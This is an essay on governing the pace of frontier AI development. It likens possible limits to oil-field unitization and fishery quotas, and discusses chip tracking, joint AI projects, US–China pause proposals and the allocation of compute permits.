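### Models that never reach the market

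A regulator that tests only the models companies sell will miss the ones they keep internal. These resemble the fish that crews throw overboard, which are never weighed at the dock. Internal models may undermine a limit more than discarded fish do, because companies can keep using them to build newer models. The AI Futures Project would therefore include internal models in any pause and let auditors see their test results. Under the model-age rule, the public would usually get a new model before the company could use it for research, which would reverse the current incentive to keep the best models internal.

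Regulators also need to find these models early, preferably before training finishes. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not easily prove to another government that no copy remained.

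### Who can see the chips?

Checking American companies requires little new technology. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government penalties and whistleblower protections, should be enough to enforce limits within the United States. The auditors would need better access than AI companies gave outside evaluators in 2026. Software that proves what a computer has run could add some assurance, because a company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its own data centres.

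A rival government might well tamper with it, so countries wanting to check on each other would need stronger tools. These include devices that monitor data moving between chips, security features inside the chips, tamper-proof cameras, and inspectors who rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the results match. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still listed hardware-based checks among the technologies that needed rapid development. If governments did not trust these checks, Barnett writes, they could resort to switching the chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm it, but customers would lose the service those chips provided.

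*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments can probably control chips in known facilities and track new ones from the factory. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips therefore pass through even fewer companies than fish or oil do.

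Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

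Better efficiency makes this problem worse. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden centre with 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same centre could produce an equally capable model in 11 days, and a centre with only 1,000 chips could do it in about 107 days. The smaller centre would use around one megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. Developers might also spread training across several small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting data traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it.

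Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement began. But hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no known owner, and that number could grow until tracking starts.

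## Could one jointly owned project replace competing AI developers?

A jointly owned project could end the race among the AI developers that joined it, much as a unit ends the race among the owners of an oil field. But the developers would have to agree on the value of chips, staff and ideas, which are harder to compare than oil leases. The project would also gain less than an oil unit does from going slowly. As of early December 2026, no group of leading developers appears to have started such a project.

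### How an oil unit runs

Oil companies usually sign two contracts to form a unit. The unit agreement, with the landowners and others who receive royalties, sets the terms for combining the leases. The unit operating agreement, among the companies, covers how they will run the field. *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements* (Smith and Libecap, 1999) examines 60 operating agreements from the United States and Canada. The oldest dated from the 1930s, and the units had between 2 and 113 owners.

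The companies appoint one of themselves as operator, usually the largest owner, because it has the most to lose if the field does badly. The contract requires only the operator's "best efforts" and lets it make the daily decisions. Detailed instructions would soon be out of date, since production often lasts 20 years or more and nobody knows how the reservoir, prices or technology will change. The other owners supervise the operator through a committee, where each company votes in proportion to its share. More important decisions need larger majorities. The contract also covers accounting, arbitration and how to replace the operator.

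A formula divides the unit's output and costs among its members, including payment for the wells and pipelines that the unit takes over from them. Most contracts divide the oil itself instead of the money from selling it, so each company sells its own share. The companies worry that selling the oil together could break antitrust laws.

The owners don't normally renegotiate their shares when they learn more about the reservoir. If new wells show that it extends under other land, they can admit the companies that lease that land. The existing owners' shares then shrink in proportion, so they don't have to reopen their bargain with one another. For example, if owners with 50, 30 and 20 percent admit a fourth with 10 percent, the first three owners' shares fall to 45, 27 and 18 percent.

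### Why shares of costs and revenues should match

Smith and Libecap argue that a unit works well only if each owner pays the same share of the costs as it receives of the output. Suppose an owner receives a fraction *s* of the revenue *R* and pays a fraction *c* of the costs *C*. Its profit is

profit = *sR* − *cC*.

If *s* and *c* are equal, this becomes *s*(*R* − *C*), a fixed share of the unit's profit. Any plan that is best for the unit is then best for every owner, so the owners can let the operator choose it.

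When the shares differ, owners may oppose good projects or support bad ones. In this invented example, Hill and Ross own a unit together and are considering two projects that would each bring in 100.

| | Whole unit | Hill, with 30% of revenue and costs | Hill, with 30% of revenue and 70% of costs | Ross, with 70% of revenue and 30% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project costing 60** | +40 | +12 | −12 | +52 |
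| **Project costing 120** | −20 | −6 | −54 | +34 |

With matching shares, Hill rightly supports the first project and opposes the second. With unequal shares, he opposes the good project and Ross supports the bad one. One owner could pay the other to agree, but they would need a new deal whenever prices or costs changed.

Most of the 60 contracts followed the rule. All 27 units with a single formula for the whole field throughout its life matched costs to output. Another 19 used one formula while natural pressure lifted the oil and a second after injection began, and matched costs to output within each period. Owners who expected a bigger share in the second period might have tried to start it early, so 18 of these contracts set the trigger for the switch in advance, such as a certain amount of gas per barrel of oil. Holding back production would only have delayed the trigger.

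Almost all the exceptions were units with separate shares for oil and gas. Of 14 such units, only one matched each owner's costs to its output across the whole field. The owners could compare amounts of oil but could not agree on how much oil a given amount of gas was worth.

### Separate shares at Prudhoe Bay

Prudhoe Bay, a huge oil field in northern Alaska, was one of those exceptions. Oil companies discovered it in 1968, and its 16 owners negotiated over a unit from 1969 to 1977. A participant later told Petroleum News that in the final months they held 15-hour sessions seven days a week.

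At Prudhoe Bay, BP's leases held much of the oil, while Exxon's and ARCO's held most of the gas above it. No pipeline existed to take the gas to market, so its value was largely a guess. The owners gave up on a single set of shares for both oil and gas, and the *Prudhoe Bay Unit Agreement* (1977) defined one area for oil and another for gas.

Suppose returning some gas to the reservoir would cost 100 in lost gas sales but produce extra oil worth 150, a net gain of 50 for the field as a whole. The last column shows how the owners would divide that gain under their actual shares.

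| Owner | Share of oil | Share of gas | Gain from returning the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BP** | 51% | 14% | +62.5 |
| **Exxon** | 22% | 42% | −9 |
| **ARCO** | 22% | 42% | −9 |
| **Others** | 5% | 2% | +5.5 |

The real disputes were similar. ARCO and Exxon wanted to extract liquids from the gas and sell them along with the oil, while BP wanted to turn the gas into a fluid that would push out more oil. ARCO operated the east of the field and BP the west. In February 1995 ARCO began putting more of the liquids into the oil pipeline, so BP put in less, and the total stayed the same. The same thing happened when ARCO raised its amount again. BP also asked a state agency for permission to build another pipeline, which would have protected its own oil but not helped the field as a whole.

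BP estimated that ARCO's plan would eventually reduce the field's output by 60 to 80 million barrels. BP was a party to the dispute, but Smith and Libecap give other evidence of waste. They say the field began to decline in 1988 because the owners couldn't agree on who should pay for equipment to handle the growing amount of gas. They found no comparable record of conflict in the Texas and Oklahoma units they checked. However, most disputes go to private mediation, so the evidence that owners prefer matching shares is stronger than the evidence that matching shares prevent disputes.

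Smith told Alaska's regulators that Prudhoe's owners first balanced their interests through a set of trades (Nelson, 2000, *Early trades created two participating areas at Prudhoe*). The trades broke down by the mid-1980s as prices, costs and the reservoir's performance changed. Smith thought the owners had failed to agree on single shares mainly because they did not want to risk everything they owned in one decision.

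The owners got their chance in 2000, when BP was buying ARCO and selling ARCO's Alaskan business to Phillips Petroleum, and ExxonMobil sued over its own rights in the field. Nelson reports in *Prudhoe ownership aligned; BP named operator* that the settlement gave ExxonMobil 36.8 percent of both oil and gas, Phillips 36.5 and BP 26.7, with BP as the only operator. With shares like these, every owner in the example would gain from returning the gas. The smaller owners still had to agree, and correcting the bargain of 1977 took 25 years in all. Nelson (2002) reports in *Open to the public?* that ChevronTexaco, which ended up with 1.16 percent, signed last, after negotiating better terms.

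### Three proposals for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. Possible members include the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The members would first agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips. They would then build one large computing centre, probably in the United States, and train a model there as a trial. If the trial went well, they would build larger centres every year or two. Chipmakers could then sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers could still train smaller models but would have to join the partnership to work at the frontier. In the last stage, the partnership could let rival countries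 check its work. Belfield would not let China join because he considers the risk of spying and theft too high.

People often call such a plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory where countries pool money for particle accelerators that few could afford alone. The name also covers projects devoted only to AI safety or to socially useful AI. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison for his plan, because frontier AI has far more military importance than particle physics. The United States led the F-35 program and allies helped pay for it, with those that contributed more receiving more technology and earlier access. The program also became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

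In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Neither this plan nor Belfield's partnership appears to have led to a joint frontier developer. Belfield rates an allied partnership as safer and more legitimate than a private or national project, but as the least feasible of the three. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow, since the AI Futures Project's example of a race to superhuman AI lasts 18 months.

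In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. This would not have required a new institution. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but the company's new principles, published that April, do not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) noted. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it proceeds. In November OpenAI argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. It now seems to prefer many competing companies under shared safety standards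 to a single project.

The promise would have been hard to enforce in any case. OpenAI could decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and how close it was to building AGI, and it could argue that it was just as close. The charter also does not say what OpenAI would receive for helping a rival, whereas an oil company that closes its wells for the good of a unit still gets its share of the oil. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's board now includes investors who receive part of its profits. They would have good reason to object to helping a rival.

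### What would each developer contribute?

None of these proposals uses an oil unit as its model, so the parallels in this table are inferences.

| Oil unit | Joint AI project | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Leases** | Chips, models, data, staff and research methods | Staff can leave, and people can copy ideas |
| **Operator, usually the largest owner** | One of the developers, or a new organization | The operator would learn its former rivals' secrets |
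| **Committee with votes in proportion to shares** | Member companies and governments | A government may insist on the final decision |
| **One formula for output and costs** | Shares of profits or access, and of computing costs | No standard measure of what each member contributes |
| **Each owner sells its own oil** | Each member sells services that use the shared model | Every copy of the model is a security risk |
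| **New leases join as the reservoir's edges become clearer** | New developers join | Nobody can map where the next one will appear |

Developers would probably disagree most about the formula. Suppose three companies are comparing ways to set their shares.

| | Share of computing power | Share of revenue | Share based on model tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 50% | 25% | 35% | 36.7% |
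| **Company B** | 30% | 55% | 30% | 38.3% |
| **Company C** | 20% | 20% | 35% | 25% |

If each company insists on the measure that suits it best, their claims will add up to 140 percent of the project. Averaging the measures gives shares that add up to 100 percent, but weighting them equally is no more correct than any other weighting. A company that expects shares to depend on computing power can also buy more chips before the deal. None of these measures would count an excellent model that a company has not yet shown anyone.

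The developers might want to split the project, as the owners of Prudhoe Bay did. A company with many customers could take a larger share of the income from products, and one with better researchers a larger share of the income from scientific discoveries. They would then disagree about how to use the chips that both kinds of work need. Giving each company a single share of the whole project would be harder to negotiate but would probably cause fewer disputes later.

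Oil companies on federal land found it easier to agree before they knew whose leases held oil. AI developers already know how many chips and customers they have, but they don't know who will build the most important future systems. This uncertainty would make agreement easier only if each developer was realistic about its chances. If three companies each expected a 50 percent chance of winning, their expected shares would add up to 150 percent of the prize.

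Belfield's plan would avoid part of this problem, since its members would pool chips that none of them owned yet. Developers could similarly keep their existing products and share only the next generation of models. But that would create a new boundary between what they own separately and what they share, and a company with popular products would have less reason to help build the models that replace them.

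Staff and ideas would be harder to pool than chips. Researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor, while an oil lease stays where it is, whoever runs the field. Smith and Libecap found that owners rarely threatened to leave a unit to get better terms, because a fight would reduce the profits they shared. But an AI company that left a joint project could take much of what it had learned from the others.

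Strict security would reduce this danger, but Belfield expects it to make hiring harder and research slower. Staff at many government sites go through intrusive background checks, need permission to travel abroad and work in windowless rooms. Foreign citizens might not qualify, which would exclude some of the people the project was supposed to bring together.

### Objections to a single project

A single developer of the most capable AI would have enormous power. Belfield acknowledges that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that a project controlled by several democratic governments would be harder to misuse than one controlled by a single company or a secretive state. Congress and the courts could also supervise the project.

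This reply is only partly convincing, because Belfield expects the United States to make the main decisions and its allies to have little formal say. In the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb afterwards. This time the allies would have more leverage, since much of the supply chain for AI chips runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They could threaten to stop cooperating, but that would give them influence only while the United States needed their help.

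Outside evaluators could also watch the operator. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to check how its models behave and how effective its safeguards are, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The owners of an oil unit have more power than these evaluators because they can vote on the operator's plans.

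With a single project, thieves would also need to break into only one organization, and a hidden flaw in its model could affect every member. Belfield argues that governments could protect one site better than companies protect several, and that in 2024 no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs. His argument is a good response to the risk of theft, but it doesn't address hidden flaws. One version of his plan would send copies of the model to licensed organizations in each country, which would give thieves more targets.

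Competing companies may find different ways to make AI safe. Belfield admits that a single project could impose one approach on everyone. The project could pay for several independent safety teams, though they would all depend on the same managers for money and chips. OpenAI proposes instead to keep the companies separate and write common standards that allow different technical approaches, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That would preserve more variety, but the companies would still race within the limits set by those standards.

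Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Members of a joint AI project could follow the example of oil units by building the model together and selling their services separately. Customers could still choose among sellers, but the companies would no longer compete to build better models. Ending that competition is the purpose of the project, so careful contract drafting probably won't satisfy the law, and Congress might have to grant an exemption. Belfield suggests that the government could rely on the Defense Production Act, but that law mainly lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

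Developers left outside would still have a reason to race. Belfield argues that an allied project would have a clear enough lead to spend time on safety, and that it would frighten China less than a purely American one. But his plan would keep China from getting the best chips, and he recognizes that a country that cannot win the race may threaten cyberattacks, blockades or even military strikes. Allies that the United States excluded might start a joint project of their own. The Slaughter oil field had a similar problem, since its 28 units and operating areas still had to protect their oil from one another.

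### Why a single project might still go too fast

The owners of a unitized oil field can profit from pumping more slowly, because this often recovers more oil. A joint AI project that delays a model by a year loses a year of income from it and gains no extra capability. Its main financial reason to wait is that a disaster could destroy its future profits. This reason is stronger for the project than for a competing company, because the project cannot lose those profits to another member and would bear all the members' losses from a disaster. But its owners may still ignore most of the harm to everyone else.

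Suppose a project can finish quickly, with a profit of 100 and a 5 percent chance of disaster, or slowly, with a profit of 95 and a 1 percent chance. If a disaster wipes out the profit, the fast plan is worth 95 to the owners and the slow one about 94, so they choose the fast plan. If a disaster would also cost the public 1,000, the fast plan adds 40 to the public's expected losses while raising the owners' expected profit by about 1.

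Governments that owned part of the project might give more weight to the public's losses, but they might also want to hurry to gain military or economic advantages. Belfield lists gaining those advantages first as a benefit of his plan, so government ownership would not guarantee caution.

The owners could instead agree in advance on when the project may build a more capable model, just as many oil units agree on when to begin injection. OpenAI has proposed a similar rule, under which separate companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.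 A single project would largely avoid the comparison problem because it could test all its models in the same way.

The second problem would remain, and this trigger would be easier to abandon than an oil unit's. Oil owners follow their trigger partly because the right time to begin injection usually benefits them all. The owners of an AI project could all profit from going ahead too early, so they might vote to change the rule unless the law prevented them.

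## Who could bind every AI developer, and who would gain?

Only governments could bind every AI developer, and as of early December 2026 none had limited how fast developers may make AI more capable. Existing laws deal mostly with how companies test, report on and release their models. One country could slow its own developers, but a limit lasting much more than a year would probably need the United States and China to agree. Limits would help some companies more than others, depending on how governments divided the permitted work among them.

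### What governments can already stop

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). That same month, however, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

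Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026), which criticizes the government for reviewing models without published criteria. The government still had not published its rules by October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats them as a de facto licensing system. Both interventions concerned access to finished models, and neither appears to have limited the training of new ones. The export controls also drew a lawsuit and questions from Congress about their legal basis before the Commerce Department withdrew them. Governor Sterling's soldiers had similarly shut the East Texas wells overnight, on authority that the courts later rejected.

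American states regulate safety practice. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has passed the first state requirement for yearly outside audits. The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break EU rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, and to require them to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. But a company that manages its risks may still train a model of any size. China's 2023 rules require a security assessment before a company offers the public an AI service that could sway opinion. They exempt models that a company uses only internally, which are the most likely to speed up AI research.

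Two bills in Congress would restrict AI development itself. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would stop one dangerous project at a time, probably late, and would not slow the field beforehand. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public.

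The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. At a summit of Pacific leaders on November 19, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his name for AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A law that limited the pace of AI would therefore need his consent or considerable Republican support.

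The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order American companies to slow down today with little preparation, although some versions might need approval from Congress. The lawsuit over the June export controls suggests that opponents would challenge such an order in court, as oil producers did in Texas.

### Would American limits help China?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as arguing that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Texas had a similar worry about Oklahoma's oil producers.

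The AI Futures Project replies, much as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies would also slow down if they had less American work to learn from. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months and expects that China would take a year to close that gap if American developers stopped. Chinese developers would then be working at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed.

The risk of theft strengthens this argument, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. By racing ahead, they might only give China a better model to steal. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses people. If China came close to overtaking, American developers could speed up again.

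*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a November proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less optimistic. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That is roughly the existing gap, and the estimate includes little allowance for how much Chinese companies would slow down without new American models to copy.

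Both estimates leave room for only a short American slowdown. The larger one depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from American work, which is hard to measure from outside. If the United States waited to resume until China had nearly caught up, China might by then have learned to advance without American help.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes the main steps:

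1. The two governments order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.
2. They trace the chips already in use through sales records and the size and power use of data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
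4. Existing companies go on training and selling models below a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI roughly as capable as the most gifted people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The plan also makes all AI research public. As in Gan's model, this would reduce what developers gain by getting ahead. It would also let outsiders check safety claims.

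The group expects China to accept because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. That is plausible, but the United States would lose its lead under the same tie. The scenario deals with this by assuming that American leaders make only good decisions.

Because the agreement might not last, the two countries do not wait longer. Arms-control treaties have often collapsed within a few decades, and better methods would eventually let people train dangerous AI with too little hardware to monitor. Some chips would also stay hidden. If the search missed 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch AI counted, about 300,000 would be unaccounted for, several times as many as a frontier training run may need. However, those chips would not all belong to one project, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a rapid acceleration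 in AI.

Critics on the forum LessWrong, where the AI Futures Project announced the plan, objected that controlling data centres would not stop ideas from spreading. One argued that researchers could still discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on ordinary computers, and wanted legal penalties for sharing such work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Publishing the research avoids that problem but also gives every hidden project the latest ideas.

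### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is stricter. The United States and China would lead its governing council and bring in as many other countries as possible. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but people could keep using existing models.

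Members would enforce the ban by locating AI chips and putting any group larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 16 together would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group of chips outside the system would therefore be almost useless for frontier training at first.

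Better methods would gradually undermine this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could do in 67 days what originally took them five years. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable, as governments already restrict some nuclear weapons research. Members would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

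Members would deny chips to countries outside the agreement and could impose sanctions on them. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt its work. The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a convincing record of making advanced AI safe.

| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Below a capability ceiling that rises over time | No new runs above 10²⁴ operations |
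| **Research** | Open to everyone | Restricted where it would advance general AI |
| **Length** | Superintelligence around 2040 | Until it is safe, perhaps decades |
| **Main cost** | Some risk from more capable AI during the 2030s | Benefits of better general AI, and some freedom of research |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their draft agreement, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. Plan A would probably win support more easily, since companies could keep improving their products. But it relies on people containing AI as capable as the best human experts, while the draft agreement would halt development well before that point.

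### Could chips do what 200-mile zones did?

Coastal states could exclude foreign boats because most fish live near land. The United States and its allies have a comparable advantage in controlling AI because a few companies under their control make nearly all of the most advanced chips. These governments can deny those chips to foreign developers, much as Iceland kept British trawlers away from its cod.

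The comparison is weaker once the chips exist, because a developer, unlike a trawler, can work from abroad by renting them over the internet. Chinese developers used overseas data centres this way to reach chips they could not import. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them, according to Lau and colleagues. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with banned chips.

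The government that controls a resource may also prefer to sell it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

Even a complete ban on chip exports would not limit American developers. Canada excluded foreign fleets from its cod grounds, then let its own boats take too many fish, and the United States could likewise deny rivals chips while letting its own developers use too much computing power. Controls that apply only to rivals also give them a strong reason to make their own chips. The law of the sea gave every coastal state its own zone, but American export controls offer China nothing in return. Plan A and the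 draft agreement try to solve this by giving China a share in controlling chips.

### Would rival governments agree to stop?

In a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues argue that two self-interested states might accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

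A simplified example shows why the last of these matters so much. Suppose the two states are level, a safe victory is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time, but 15 percent of its victories end in a catastrophe that costs both states *C*. Racing against a paused rival is then worth

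0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1), racing is worth 0.63, so each state races. If a catastrophe is three times as bad (*C* = 3), racing is worth only 0.36, and a state does better by pausing as long as its rival pauses too.

| Cost of a catastrophe, *C* | Stable outcome in the example |
|---|---|
| **Below about 2** | Both race |
| **About 2 to 22** | Both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other |
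| **Above about 22** | Both pause |

When one state is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. American critics of a pause fear this outcome. As with competing labs, a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

They also argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing it until it is demonstrably safe. But the leaders of both countries have to judge *C* to be high, and an opinion poll is weak evidence that they do. A government also has to be able to check that its rival has paused, which the model does not guarantee.

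Talks between the U.S. and China have not yet addressed the speed of AI development. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

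Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

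An incident channel could help each government learn what the other regards as dangerous. But it does not let either count the other's chips or see inside its data centres, so it provides little of the assurance they would need for a joint pause.

### Would limits protect the leading companies?

Leading AI companies have asked for rules, and their critics suspect them of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulations that suited it. Economists call winning such regulations regulatory capture. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff that a new one cannot, so it may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

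Inconsistent rules can have the same effect. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in December 2026 that differing state laws weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group wants a single national standard, so it has an interest in this argument. Legislators can exempt small companies by setting a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). But a newcomer would lose this protection once it grew large enough to compete with the leaders.

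The companies' best reply is that a common rule, as in Gan's model, lets each of them be more careful without falling behind the others. Some proposed limits would also hurt the leaders badly. A company that could use only 5 percent of its computing power to develop new capabilities would give up much of the computing power it uses to stay ahead. The AI Futures Project adds that officials could not easily use such a rule to punish a company they disliked, because the same percentage would apply to everyone.

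Alaska's halibut quotas ended a dangerous race and also made the first quota holders rich. Similarly, a rule that fixes every AI company's position would benefit whoever is ahead, even if its supporters sincerely fear a catastrophe. It is therefore better to judge a proposal by its terms than by its supporters' motives, especially by whether new companies could still enter the field and whether the leaders would have to pay for the positions they keep.

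### Who would get the permits?

A ceiling on capability or on the size of a training run would not need permits, because it applies to each model separately and governments do not have to divide a total among developers. That makes it simpler than limiting fishing, where every boat's catch comes out of a common total. But if every additional developer adds its own risk of catastrophe, a government may also want to cap the industry's total research, and then it has to decide how much each developer may do.

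Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for this, so the following example borrows from fishing. Suppose a government halves the computing power that four companies use to make AI more capable, from 200 units to 100. It issues one permit per unit, and companies can trade permits for $100 million each.

| | Past use | Permits based on past use | Equal permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 100 | 50, worth $5 billion | 25, worth $2.5 billion |
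| **Company B** | 60 | 30, worth $3 billion | 25, worth $2.5 billion |
| **Company C** | 40 | 20, worth $2 billion | 25, worth $2.5 billion |
| **Company D (new)** | 0 | 0 | 25, worth $2.5 billion |

A and B would back permits based on past use, while C and D would prefer equal ones. Basing permits on past use is the easiest method to get past the companies that could block a limit, since they would keep their relative positions, but it would also give the most permits to whoever had raced hardest. Companies that expected this method would build up a record of use beforehand, as Alaska's halibut fishers did with their catches, unless the government based permits on a year that had already ended.

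Equal permits would instead reward companies for splitting up. If A split into three companies, there would be six claimants, and A's three would hold half of the permits. To prevent this, regulators would have to treat companies with the same owner as one. They would also have to decide which newcomers were serious, because anyone could found an AI company to claim permits and sell them. Small oil producers in Texas won a similar advantage when the state gave each well a quota.

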